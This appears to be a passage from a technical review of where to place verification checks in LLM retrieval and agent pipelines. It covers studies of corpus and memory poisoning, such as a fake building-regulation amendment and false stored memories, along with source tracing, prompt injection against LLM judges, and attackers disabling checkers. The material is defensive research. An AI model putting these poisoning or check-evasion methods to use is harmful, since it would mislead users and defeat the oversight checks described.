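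Yingyan He's 2026 master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, shows how a fake update can mislead a system that answers questions about UK building regulations. In three cases, the attack added an invented 2026 amendment that changed one official value, such as the minimum width of certain escape stairs from 800 mm to 900 mm. All 18 answers, from repeated runs on two collections, gave the invented value and stated that it had replaced the old one. The automatic scoring marked many of these answers as correct because they also gave the true value, though they attributed it to an earlier edition.

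### Official tables and approved documents

A page's origin can help distinguish a real amendment from a fake one with equally convincing wording. Yingyan He tested one check that compares each sentence of the answer with the evidence it cites, and two that use official records. The first of these two uses an official table of 145 values taken from the regulations. The second, the approved-document filter, favours text from files on an official list whose digital fingerprints match the originals, so an edited copy fails. The test attack planted five passages for each of 72 questions and left 78 others alone.

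| Check | Correct, targeted questions | Attacker's answer | Refused, targeted questions | Correct, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 15.7% | 0% | 90% |
| Official table of values | 45% | 16.7% | 0% | 87% |
| Approved documents | 86% | 2.3% | 0% | 92% |
| Each sentence against its cited evidence | 5% | 4.6% | 72% | 15% |

The official table had no measurable effect, since its small changes were within the normal variation between runs. This result reflects the design of the check more than the usefulness of official tables in general. The system stores its documents both as passages and as a graph of facts, and the check removed only links in the graph that contradicted a listed value. The planted passages still reached the generator, and most of them claimed that a different rule applied rather than giving a wrong number for the listed one. Checking against trusted values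 worked well in the chemistry study by Polat and colleagues, where a program compared values in the finished answer with a database.

The sentence check lowered the attack success rate mainly by refusing to answer. It never found a contradiction. It only marked sentences as unconfirmed, in true answers as well as false ones.

The approved-document filter worked because the planted files were not on the list, and it did not check whether they were true. In one run, about 55 planted passages per question were among the candidates, and none reached the generator. The filter needs careful configuration, because a variant with a different search setting lowered accuracy on clean documents by 32 percentage points.

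Such a filter would also be expected to exclude a genuine update that nobody has added to the list. The thesis tested this with a real 2026 amendment and 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 3 correctly without the amendment, 16 with the amendment on the list, and 17 with the amendment in the collection but not on the list. Leaving the amendment off the list did not lower the score because the filter blocked only its passages. Its content still reached the generator through descriptions in the graph, which were not linked to a source. Planted content reached the generator the same way. Closing this gap would make the filter safer but would probably also block true amendments until somebody approved them.

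Yingyan He therefore recommends controlling who may add documents. An organisation would admit each document, including official amendments, through a logged process that verifies its origin before the system indexes it. The system would name the edition each answer relies on and the date that edition came into force, and a person would confirm any value that affects safety. For the staff assistant, this could mean that only the personnel department can publish leave policies and that it withdraws the old page when it adds a new one, so that a single correction is no longer outnumbered by conflicting pages.

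This shifts trust to the people who run the process. An insider with permission to publish could still plant a false page, and a slow approval process would leave the assistant giving last year's policy. A search engine cannot approve every web page in this way. Xiang and colleagues argue that a good search engine still offers some protection, because an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. That is plausible for popular questions but much less so for obscure ones, such as those about the invented hot dog contest.

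### Finding the planted pages afterwards

If a false answer gets through, the operator can at least find the pages behind it. RAGOrigin, which Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Who Taught the Lie?*, starts from a user's report that contains the question and the wrong answer. It then works in three steps:

1. It ranks the documents by similarity to the question and runs the generator on one batch at a time. It continues down the ranking until enough batches produce a different answer, which limits the search to a small part of the collection.
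2. It scores each document in that part on its similarity to the question, its relevance in meaning, and how strongly it leads the generator towards the wrong answer, and averages the three scores.
3. It divides the documents into two groups by score and treats the high-scoring group as planted.

The method needs no access to the internals of the search component or the language model. The researchers tested it against 15 attacks on seven datasets, one of which had 16.7 million texts, and report high accuracy and little overhead. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) presents a newer method that looks for the individual words in the retrieved documents that drive the answer.

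RAGOrigin helps only after someone notices the error, and an employee who believes "6 weeks" will not report it. It also depends on honest reports. If an attacker reported the true answer, "16 weeks", as false, RAGOrigin would probably trace it to the genuine handbook page, so the operator should confirm that an answer is wrong before deleting its source.

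## Where in a pipeline of many steps should checks sit?

Checks help most right after a step that later steps build on, and before the system does something it can't undo. The final output still needs a check, because no later step can correct it. Where checks sit matters more in pipelines longer than the staff assistant's. In some products, one model plans the work, others summarise documents, another writes the answer, and the system stores new information for later conversations.

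### How errors accumulate

Suppose a pipeline has four steps, and each introduces an error 5% of the time, independently of the others. A run is free of errors only if all four steps go right, so the share of runs with at least one error is

1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%.

If each step in a ten-step pipeline is 95% accurate and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 40%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a model can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps before its chance of making no errors falls below s, where p is its accuracy at each step. That chance falls to 50% after about 14 steps at 95% accuracy, and after about 69 steps at 99%.

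This arithmetic alone gives no reason to check early. If a checker fixes 80% of errors wherever it sits, checking after every step lowers each step's error rate to 1% and leaves 3.9% of runs with an error. A single check at the end also leaves 3.9%, with a quarter as many checks. Early checks do better only if errors spread or become harder to recognise as they move through the pipeline.

Errors spread because the steps are not independent. If the planning step mistakes parental leave for sick leave, the search, the summary and the answer will also be wrong. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) therefore treats the independent-error formula as only a rough guide. If each of these four steps fails 5% of the time, the share of runs containing an error can range from 5%, when all four steps fail in the same runs, to 20%, when no two failures occur in the same run. *Traceability and Accountability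 in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) found that most of a pipeline's unrecoverable failures began with a flawed plan in the first step.

A model can also become less accurate after its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues had models look up numbers and keep a running total, and rewrote earlier turns to vary the share of errors. The higher that share, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason before answering largely avoided it, so it probably matters less in current products. But a reasoning model will still go wrong if an earlier step gives it a false figure it can't check.

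Adding a second model as a checker does not make the errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if the models are accurate or come from the same developer.

### Checking a number before it becomes a story

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested whether errors become harder to recognise as they pass through a pipeline of four agents. A researcher took figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into a report, and a reviewer edited it. They planted 346 false numbers after the first step. In their example, a planted figure of $71.2 billion replaces Boeing's true cost of sales, $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% increase on the previous year, and the writer attributes the increase to supply-chain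 problems.

GPT-4o, judging by plausibility alone, detected 72% of the planted errors in the researcher's output and 51% in the final report. A program that compared the numbers with reference values detected 92% in the researcher's output and 67% in the final report. The program can't look up a number once it has been turned into a derived percentage or a sentence about "cost headwinds".

In a further test, 60.7% of the planted errors reached the final report when the pipeline had no checks. A check at the end reduced this to 58.4%, and the same check after each handoff reduced it to 16.2%. The three early checks added about 0.9 seconds in total. However, the reports were less internally consistent with the early checks, scoring an average of 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.44 with the end check. In about a third of interventions, the check removed a false number but the next agent failed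 to insert the right one.

Singh and Pawar's design exaggerates the benefit of checking early. They planted every error after the first step, so the first check was bound to provide most of the benefit. Their end check could report errors but not correct them, so it could hardly do better than no check. Since their program detected 67% of the errors in finished reports, an end check that could send a report back would probably have done much better than 58.4%.

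*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) planted faults at every position in more than 100 workflows. Faults in the last step did the most damage to the final result, followed by faults in the first. Later steps often corrected faults in the middle, except faults in steps that combined many inputs. When it cannot check every step, *Sherlock* therefore prioritizes the last step, then the first, then the steps with the most inputs.

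They had good reason to limit the budget, since one check on one output could cost up to 53.2 times as much as producing the output and take up to 28.9 times as long. To save time, their system starts the next steps while the check runs in the background, and redoes them if the check changes the output. If a check leaves the output unchanged 80% of the time, the expected waste is 20% of the work done during the check. Running checks in the background cut the time to a fully checked result by 22% to 49% on average, depending on the benchmark.

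### Tracing a claim back to its source

A developer who doesn't know which step causes the errors can look for it in finished runs. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents a method for this, developed at Microsoft, that represents a run as a directed graph. Each node is a piece of text, and an arrow from text u to text v means that the system used u as input when it wrote v. The source documents have no incoming arrows, and the final answer has no outgoing ones. Each text also has a stage number, which starts at 1 for the sources.

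VeriTrail works backwards from the final answer:

1. Claimify, the extraction method described earlier, splits the answer into claims. VeriTrail then handles each claim separately.
2. VeriTrail takes the texts that went directly into the answer, splits them into sentences and numbers the sentences. A language model picks the numbers of those that strongly imply that the claim, or part of it, is true or false. A program discards any number that does not exist, so the model cannot invent evidence.
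3. A language model labels the claim fully supported, not fully supported or inconclusive. If the model picked no sentences, the label is "not fully supported".
4. VeriTrail moves one step back. After a supported or inconclusive verdict, it follows only the texts that supplied evidence. After an unsupported verdict, it follows all the texts it has just checked, in case the model overlooked something.
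5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it reaches the sources, runs out of texts, or gets q unsupported verdicts in a row, where the user chooses q.

To locate an error, VeriTrail finds n, the last round with a "fully supported" verdict before the final "not fully supported". The error probably entered at

{stage(v) : v supplied evidence in round n and v is not a source}.

Suppose the staff assistant summarises each handbook page, combines the summaries into a benefits overview and answers from the overview. Its answer says that parental leave is on full pay. With q = 2, the trace would be:

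| Round | Text checked | Relevant sentence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benefits overview (stage 3) | "Parental leave is 16 weeks on full pay" | Fully supported |
| 2 | Page summary (stage 2) | "Parental leave is paid at 80% of salary" | Not fully supported |
| 3 | Handbook page (stage 1) | "Pay during parental leave is 80% of salary" | Not fully supported |

The error entered at stage 3, when the system wrote the overview. If the verdict in every round is "not fully supported", VeriTrail attributes the error to the final answer. In an example from Microsoft's *VeriTrail*, a shorter account of the method, an answer attributed slow car sales in China partly to the difficulty of repairing electric-car batteries. One text used to produce the answer linked battery problems to slow car sales, and another linked them to China's electric-car market, but neither supported the whole claim.

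For a supported claim, the trace shows the sentences that lead from the answer to the source. It can also combine evidence from several texts when no single text supports the claim alone.

### How well the tracing works

Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on two sets of material:

- Books: summaries of 22 books, averaging 118,000 tokens each. A model summarised chunks of a book, then repeatedly summarised the summaries. The test used 734 claims.
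- News: answers to 20 questions about 1,479 articles, produced by GraphRAG. This system extracts people, things and relationships from the articles, writes reports on groups of them and combines the reports into an answer. The test used 560 claims, and the graph for each question had about 114,000 texts.

Human annotators judged whether the sources supported the final claims, though for the books the researchers reused many earlier labels. The table gives each method's recall and precision for unsupported claims. In the "Search" method, GPT-4o judged each claim against the 15 closest passages. VeriTrail also used GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini received the sources directly, although about a fifth of the news articles did not fit into GPT-4.1 mini's input. The last three rows are entailment classifiers.

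| Method | Recall, books | Precision, books | Recall, news | Precision, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, q = 1 | 87% | 44% | 90% | 55% |
| VeriTrail, q = 3 | 71% | 76% | 56% | 85% |
| Search | 70% | 40% | 58% | 66% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31% | 34% | 70% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18% | 68% | 29% | 61% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 60% | 30% | 43% | 75% |
| AlignScore | 62% | 27% | 55% | 38% |
| INFUSE | 82% | 17% | 100% | 25% |

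INFUSE reached 100% recall on news by flagging nearly everything. VeriTrail with q = 1 had a balanced accuracy (the average of the recall for supported and unsupported claims) of 85% on books and 83% on news, compared with 77% and 74% for Search, the best of the other methods. With q = 3, VeriTrail needs more unsupported verdicts before it stops, so it raises fewer false alarms but misses more errors.

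Tracing alone does not explain the improvement. When the researchers kept tracing but replaced the evidence-selecting model with an ordinary similarity search, results on books were worse than with search alone at two of three settings. On news, this version still beat search alone, so tracing probably helped there.

With GPT-4o and q = 1, VeriTrail cost $0.90 per claim on books and $1.22 on news, compared with $1.65 and $2.41 for human annotators. A news answer had about 28 claims, so tracing a whole answer cost roughly $34, and would cost about $4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. That is too much for every answer from a staff assistant, but reasonable for a sample of past answers.

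Such a sample can show where to put a cheaper permanent check. Of the unsupported news claims that VeriTrail correctly flagged, it traced 41% to the reports on groups of entities and 22% to the final answer. For books, it traced 47% to the middle layer of summaries and 32% to the final summary. Developers of either system should probably consider a check in the middle, although the placement rule in *Sherlock* would rank that position last unless the step combines many inputs.

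VeriTrail's error locations are less certain than its verdicts, however, because the human annotators judged only the final claims. Nobody confirmed that an error entered where VeriTrail placed it. Different versions of VeriTrail mostly agreed on the pattern, but they could share the same bias. VeriTrail also needs a record of every intermediate text, and it treats the sources as true, so a claim from a planted page would pass. Microsoft uses it only for research.

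### False memories

Some agents store notes or past conversations and search them later. A false statement in an ordinary answer misleads one reader, but one stored in memory can affect every later conversation in which the agent retrieves it.

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, measured this on Aegis, a memory system made by Karunanidhi's company. The test used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark in which each answer lies somewhere in about 50 past chat sessions. For each question, a language model wrote three short exchanges that stated a false answer in ordinary words. For example, one user has 20 Spotify playlists, and the planted exchange gives the number as 15. The planted text contained no instructions to the agent, and nobody had tuned it to the search component.

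The 360 false memories made up only 1.2% of the stored text but cut accuracy from 0.850 to 0.300. The attack was targeted, and it assumes that the attacker knows what the user will ask and can imitate the wording. The agent retrieved 15 memories per question, of which an average of 3 were planted, and a planted memory always ranked first.

Aegis screens each memory before storing it. It checks for malformed input, passwords and other secrets, and known patterns of hidden instructions, and then uses a language model to classify suspicious text. With all four stages, it caught 83% of the hidden instructions in one test set and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious-looking words. The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate of 1.5% alongside the 83%, but that rate is for the version without the language model. Aegis accepted all 360 false memories.

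A better screen of the same kind would not have helped much, because it would still read only the text. The memory "You have 15 playlists on Spotify" is false for this user but would be true for a user who has 15 playlists, and the screen would have to treat both cases the same way. To recognise the false one, it would need outside evidence, such as the user's Spotify account.

This argument is strongest for private facts. A language model might reject a false statement about a well-known public fact because its training provides outside evidence. A screen could also compare a new memory with older ones and detect that a count of 15 playlists conflicts with an earlier count of 20. But the user may have deleted five playlists, so a conflict is a reason to check the account rather than refuse the memory.

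### Ranking memories by origin

Since the screen let everything through, the remaining defence was to rank memories partly by where they came from. Leaving out some minor terms, the score in Aegis is

score = w_s × similarity to the question + w_t × trust,

where trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted channels, such as web pages and the output of tools. An untrusted memory therefore outranks one of the user's own only if its advantage in similarity is greater than 0.7 × w_t / w_s.

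By default, w_t was 0.15 and w_s was 0.60, which gives a margin of 0.175. The planted memories repeated the wording of the questions and had an advantage of 0.32, more than enough to overcome the margin. Accuracy was 0.317, within chance variation of the 0.300 measured without this defence. Karunanidhi then set w_t to 0.35 and w_s to 0.45. The margin rose to 0.544, most planted memories dropped out of the results, and accuracy recovered to 0.475.

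The higher weight had a serious drawback. At that setting, an untrusted memory that matches the question perfectly scores 0.45. One of the user's own memories with a similarity of only 0.46 scores 0.207 + 0.245 = 0.452, so it ranks higher. Fifteen such memories fill the list, and a long chat history on related topics will usually contain that many.

To test this, Karunanidhi removed the attack and marked the memories with the right answers as untrusted. This could happen if an agent had learned them from a web page or a calendar tool. Without ranking by origin, accuracy was 0.8583. With the higher weight on origin, it fell to 0.0417, or 5 of 120 questions, because none of the memories with the answers reached the model. The model mostly answered that it did not know, which is at least safer than repeating a falsehood.

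In a milder test, Karunanidhi restored the attack and also marked as untrusted 18.7% of the stored text, all of it harmless and irrelevant to the questions. The higher weight then raised accuracy from 0.317 to 0.700. That is close to a best case, because removing untrusted text could only help.

Karunanidhi concludes that no weight in this formula is usable, but the experiments tested only two settings, too few to establish this. For example, setting w_t to 0.25 and w_s to 0.50 would give a margin of 0.35, which would be just enough to stop this attack and would penalize honest untrusted text less. But an attacker who matched the questions more closely could get past that margin, so the conclusion may be right in practice.

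The paper proposes a limit on how many retrieved memories may come from untrusted channels, but Karunanidhi has not built it. The limit would need to be below three to change what was retrieved in this test, because the undefended agent retrieved three untrusted memories out of 15.

### Amazon's guidance on memory

AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* advises developers to check content before an agent stores it. The main steps are:

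- Compare each output with its reference text before storage, with a stricter threshold where safety is at stake.
- For important outputs, have a second model compare the output with the original context. AWS warns against relying on the model that wrote the output to report its own uncertainty.
- Store the confidence score and the result of the check with each memory.
- If a check later finds a false statement, flag everything that the agent stored in the same session for another check, and warn other agents to discard what they read.
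- Mark outdated memories as invalid instead of deleting them, so that somebody can trace how an error spread.

This should work well when an agent invents something, because the reference text won't support the invention. It would do less against Karunanidhi's attack, because a false statement from a planted web page passes if the check uses that page as its reference. The later steps are more useful here, because they limit the damage once somebody notices the error. AWS gives no figures for how much any of this helps.

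### Comparing the places for a check

The table compares four places for a check. Its entries are partly inferred from the studies above because no study has compared all four on the same system.

| Place | Delay | Cost | Damage it can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before storage | Little for the user, if the agent checks after replying | One check per memory, including memories that nobody ever uses | An error that would affect many later conversations |
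| At retrieval | A little on every question | Very low for ranking, higher if a model reads each memory | Use of a false memory that is already in storage |
| Before an irreversible action | The action waits, perhaps for a person | High per check, but on few occasions | Harm that the system cannot undo |
| At the end | The whole answer waits | One check per answer, or one per claim | Errors from the last step, and earlier ones that are still recognisable |

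A check at the end works better if it can send the work back. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of checking the work of seven coding models. In the best group of methods, a separate model reviewed the finished work, ran its own tests and returned its findings for repair. This raised average accuracy by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on one benchmark, at 1.13 to 1.25 times the original cost, and by 3.9 to 6.6 points on another, at almost no extra cost. Rejecting the work and telling the same model to continue raised accuracy by 2.1 to 6.2 points, but cost about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much as no check. Reminders during the work cost little but helped less on average. A staff assistant answering a question about parental leave may gain less from a reviewer, because there is no code to run.

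The system has to wait for the check's result before it takes an irreversible action. Running the check in the background, as *Sherlock* does, is fine for a draft, which the system can discard, but the system cannot recall a payment or an email. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends mostly on the possible loss. Suppose 2% of an agent's payroll changes are wrong, each wrong change costs $500 to fix, and a check catches 80% of them. The check then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × $500 = $8 per change, which might pay for a minute of a clerk's time. At the same error and catch rates, it would save only 8 cents per answer to a routine question, where a mistake might cost $5.

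Developers often leave out human approval steps. *Agentproof* (2026) describes a program that examines the plan of an agent's workflow before anyone runs it. It can test whether the agent could reach a destructive tool without human review, or take two sensitive actions with no review between them. Missing approvals were common among 18 example workflows. The program takes less than a second even for plans with thousands of steps, so a developer can run it after every change to the workflow. The program confirms only that the approval step exists, and the person at that step still needs evidence to judge whether the agent's request is right.

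## Which assumptions of the check can an attacker break?

An attacker can get past a checking stage by corrupting its sources, misleading readers with true claims, giving instructions to its judge, or stopping it from running. An attacker can also make the stage block correct answers. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 53 attacks, and fewer than a quarter of them have a matching defence, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026).

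### "The checker's own sources are clean"

A checker that searches its own collection does not depend on the pages the generator received, but this helps only if nobody has planted text in that collection too. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a few planted passages can mislead a fact-checker that also has credible evidence.

Checkers that learn from examples can also pick up errors from contaminated training evidence. Qazi and colleagues tested this with a small classifier that judges whether news and political claims are true. Each training example had a claim, its correct label and the evidence a search had found for it. They used two benchmarks, RAWFC, which has three labels, and LIAR-RAW, which has six, from "pants on fire" to true.

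For each training claim, a language model wrote five fluent sentences supporting a wrong label. These sentences made up 3.1% of the training evidence for RAWFC and 7.4% for LIAR-RAW, but they closely matched the claims, so the search often returned them. In the worst case, they filled 35.2% of the top ten results, and the classifier's F1 fell from 0.280 to 0.148, a relative loss of 46.9%.

Those figures come from a single training run. Averages over five runs confirm a loss of about half on LIAR-RAW but only about 7% on RAWFC. The LIAR-RAW classifier was also weak before contamination. Guessing among six equally common labels would give an F1 of about 0.17, so the contaminated classifier did no better than guessing.

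The evidence in the final test was clean, so the damage came entirely from what the classifier had learned. In training, sentences that confidently supported a claim often came with the label "false", which may have taught the classifier to reject claims even when real evidence supported them. If a developer later removed the planted text from the live collection, the classifier would stay damaged until somebody retrained it.

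The researchers' defence, GLAD, filters the evidence before the classifier receives it:

1. A search retrieves 20 sentences for a claim.
2. GLAD measures how similar each sentence is in meaning to the other 19, on average. The first suspicion score is 1 minus that average, because a planted sentence has to match the claim but tends to disagree with the real evidence.
3. It sorts the sentences into three clusters by wording and treats the largest cluster as genuine. The second suspicion score is 0.6 × (distance from the centre of the largest cluster) + 0.4 × (1 − the share of the 20 sentences that are in the sentence's own cluster).
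4. It rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1, averages them and keeps the ten least suspicious sentences.

For example, a sentence in a cluster of 3, at a distance of 0.7 from the centre of the largest cluster, gets a wording score of 0.42 + 0.34 = 0.76. A sentence in the largest cluster, which has 14 members, at a distance of 0.3 from its centre, gets 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.30.

The table gives the classifier's average F1 over five runs, with two search models. RAGDefender and TrustRAG are the filters described earlier, but this study used only TrustRAG's clustering step.

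| Benchmark and search model | Clean | Contaminated, no defence | RAGDefender | TrustRAG | GLAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAWFC, Nomic | 0.556 | 0.519 | 0.507 | 0.545 | 0.570 |
| RAWFC, Qwen | 0.574 | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.563 | 0.563 |
| LIAR-RAW, Nomic | 0.271 | 0.140 | 0.151 | 0.201 | 0.236 |
| LIAR-RAW, Qwen | 0.266 | 0.133 | 0.137 | 0.226 | 0.239 |

On LIAR-RAW, GLAD recovered 73% and 80% of the lost F1. Qazi and colleagues conclude that neither older defence, RAGDefender or TrustRAG, recovers performance consistently. RAGDefender recovered at most 8% and in one case increased the loss, which they attribute to its removing too much genuine evidence. Their conclusion is fair for RAGDefender but harsh on TrustRAG, which recovered 47% to 73%. The losses on RAWFC were about as large as the variation between runs, so the recovery percentages there mean little.

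GLAD removed 70% to 86% of the planted sentences, whereas discarding ten of the 20 at random would remove about half. The wording score alone removed 17% to 27%, so it mostly discarded genuine evidence. Yet adding it to the similarity score improved detection in every setting. The researchers did not expect this. They did not test GLAD against an attacker who knew about it.

On clean evidence, GLAD changed F1 by at most 0.012, so a developer could leave it on all the time. But these benchmarks have dozens of evidence sentences per claim. A staff handbook may give the length of parental leave in one sentence, and a filter that always discards half of the results could remove it. If planted sentences outnumbered genuine ones, both scores would probably favour the planted ones.

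Outside evidence can help where filtering fails. *Attacks by Content* (2025) recommends that AI agents consult databases of published fact-checks, because misleading claims often recur. Researchers usually avoid using these databases in experiments because no fact-check exists when a claim first appears, but developers have no reason to avoid them in a product. Published fact-checks would not help verify a private fact such as a leave policy.

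*The Facade of Truth* (2026) proposes a different safeguard, which instructs a language model to explain how a piece of evidence could change people's beliefs about a claim and to issue a warning if the evidence implies that the claim is true. As worded, the instruction would also produce a warning about a genuine page that supports a true claim, so the warning may make a judge more careful but cannot identify the planted page.

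### "An answer made of supported claims is not misleading"

Suppose the handbook limits parental leave to employees with a year of service. The answer "Parental leave is 16 weeks at 80% of salary" would mislead a new employee, even though the handbook supports every claim in it.

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, measured how much such an omission affects a standard score. They had a language model answer 6,733 questions, then removed or falsified the most important fact in each answer. FActScore, the share of claims that are supported, was 83.6% on open-ended questions both before and after the removal. Falsifying the fact lowered it only to 78.8%, because the other claims were still true.

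Their alternative labels the facts an answer needs as vital or merely useful. For questions with one right answer, removing the key fact cut the share of vital facts present from 52% to 27%. The measure is useful for comparing systems but not for blocking individual answers, because a rule that flagged any answer missing a vital fact would flag 68% of the altered answers and 54% of the originals.

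Language-model judges have the same weakness. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested judges on clinical notes written from consultation transcripts. They took notes they had checked for completeness and made 293 flawed copies with a fact removed and 202 with something added or altered. Given both versions, eight simple judge designs scored the flawed copy lower 79% to 94% of the time for additions and alterations, but only 50% to 63% for omissions, where guessing gives 50%. Fox works for a company that evaluates AI systems.

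Fox and colleagues explain that a judge asked "Is anything missing?" has no text to check. Telling the judge to look for omissions mostly made it more likely to flag any note, complete or not. The two designs that did this with a yes-or-no verdict, one using a single vote and the other eight, flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions and 32% of the complete ones.

The check worked better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A pipeline that did this in separate steps caught 24.6% of omissions with 2.7% false alarms. A single prompt with the same procedure caught 36.9% with 6.2% false alarms, and cost about a tenth as much for a single note. Both still miss most omissions, and both fail when a fact is missing from its main place in the note but restated in full elsewhere. The thresholds did not carry over to notes from commercial products,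 so a developer would have to set new ones.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) changes a fact in the source and measures whether the summary depends on it, instead of searching the summary for that fact. If the change has little effect, the summary probably omits the fact, but the result also depends on how the source words it.

All these methods take their list of facts from the source. If an attacker deletes the one-year rule from the handbook page, the rule won't be on the list, and the check cannot detect that the answer omits it. A fixed list kept separately from the source would help. For example, the personnel department could require every answer about leave to cover eligibility, length and pay.

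An answer can also mislead through the order of its claims. "The company cut Dana's hours. Dana complained to the union" suggests that the cut prompted the complaint, while the reverse order suggests retaliation. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) rearranged true events from summaries of books and television episodes into misleading stories. FActScore, which judges each claim separately, did no better than guessing at telling these stories from accurate summaries (AUROC 0.50). The best existing method, GPT-4o mini reading the whole text, reached 0.64.

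Their own method, DoveScore, also checks the order of events. For n correctly stated events, its order score is

1 − (pairs of events in the wrong order) / (n(n − 1)/2).

With five events there are ten pairs, so two pairs in the wrong order give a score of 0.8. The method multiplies this score by the share of correct events, then combines the result with a separate score for unordered facts. Its AUROC was only 0.65. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family did better than smaller ones when they read the whole text, so a current model might do considerably better than any of these.

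Political half-truths often mislead by leaving out context. In *The Missing Parts*, Tang, Wang and Tung (2025) add a step to existing fact-checkers. The step infers what a claim is meant to imply and looks for evidence that the claim leaves out, and it raised F1 on half-true claims by up to 16 points.

Padding hides errors from checkers that average over claims. An answer with one false claim out of four scores 75%, and adding 16 true but irrelevant claims raises it to 95%. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found that VeriScore, a common metric, counts supported claims even if they are irrelevant or repeated. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered the scores of long answers by 4 to 15 percentage points. But of the removed claims on which two human annotators agreed, only 55% were irrelevant, so such a filter is safer to use for scoring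 than for deleting text. It is also safer to flag any contradicted claim, however many true ones surround it.

Vague wording is a related problem because it is hard to refute. For example, "Employees may receive up to 16 weeks of leave, depending on circumstances" leaves out the one-year rule for new employees. *SoK: Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026) explains that logic can establish whether a conclusion follows from the evidence, but not what a reader will infer from the wording. The survey also found no criterion that guarantees splitting a claim into parts preserves its truth.

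Exact checks do better when the answer is a number. The same survey describes VeriFin, which compares financial claims with filed data and uses a solver. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92. To give the checker specific values it can refute, designers could similarly require a staff assistant to state the number of weeks, the rate of pay and the conditions, or to say that it does not have them.

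### "The judge treats what it reads as data"

A language-model judge receives its instructions and the text it must assess as one stream of words, so text in an answer or a retrieved page can act as an instruction and change the verdict. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of prompt injection among the weaknesses of automated fact-checking. The survey also found much less research on language models as vulnerable parts of a fact-checker than on their use by attackers or defenders.

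Qazi and colleagues point out that a checker that uses a language model instead of a small classifier could compare passages and notice that one is false, but would also be more likely to follow an instruction hidden in a passage.

Researchers have tested screening text before the judge reads it as one countermeasure. The screens described earlier caught 83% of hidden instructions in one study and all of the more obvious ones in another. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently had a 17% chance of getting past the first screen, there would be an 84% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded. The operator should therefore also limit how many pages one source can add.

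Developers also have to make sure that the screen covers everything the judge reads, including retrieved pages, which Amazon's filter can skip by default.

A warning in the prompt takes fewer resources but is unreliable. The warning that Dahal and Xiong gave to generators backfired, so a similar one may not protect a judge.

Restricting what the judge can do should limit the damage. The judge needs no tools or access to other data, and it can return a fixed label instead of free text. An entailment classifier or a database lookup has no written instructions to override, but an attacker may still find text that it misjudges.

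A system can also give the judge one passage at a time, so that a hidden instruction affects only one verdict. But systems commonly take the highest support score over all passages, so one false verdict is enough to make a claim pass. To prevent this, the system would also have to require support from an approved document, or from several sources that an attacker is unlikely to control together.

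### "The check runs and the system obeys its verdict"

An attacker or an ordinary bug can disable the checking component by causing a fault in the software or hardware it runs on. The system must then either release the answer unchecked (failing open) or withhold it (failing closed).

The choice depends on what else the failure reveals. Suppose, as before, that a correct answer is worth 1, a false one costs C and no answer is worth 0. If a share b of the unchecked answers is false, withholding them is better when

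C > (1 − b)/b.

If the check fails at random and 2% of answers are false, withholding answers is better only when C exceeds 49, so an assistant that answers routine questions might reasonably fail open. But an attacker who can disable the check will do so when the system is about to give a false answer. If half of the answers during such a failure are false, withholding is better whenever C exceeds 1. The error rate in normal operation is therefore a poor guide to how a system should fail, and a product that gives drug doses or makes payments should fail closed.

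A system that fails closed can still help the user. The staff assistant could link to the approved handbook page without generating an answer, retry the check, or pass the question to the personnel department. These options also reduce the harm from a different attack, in which someone repeatedly crashes the check to stop the assistant from answering.

A checker that returns nothing can also appear to have found no errors, because some software counts only the claims that the checker rejects. Amatya and colleagues ran into a harmless version of this problem when scoring a model whose answers often contained no checkable claims. Its precision on one dataset was 10% if such answers counted as zero and 78% if they were excluded. In a product, "no claims found", "check timed out" and "all claims supported" should be separate results, and only the last should release the answer automatically.

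The rest of the pipeline must then act on the result. Amazon's automated reasoning service, for example, only reports its findings, so a mistake in the developer's code can let a rejected answer through. In a safer design, the delivery component refuses any text without a recent approval for that exact wording. This would also stop a later component from changing an approved answer without another check.

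### "False alarms are harmless"

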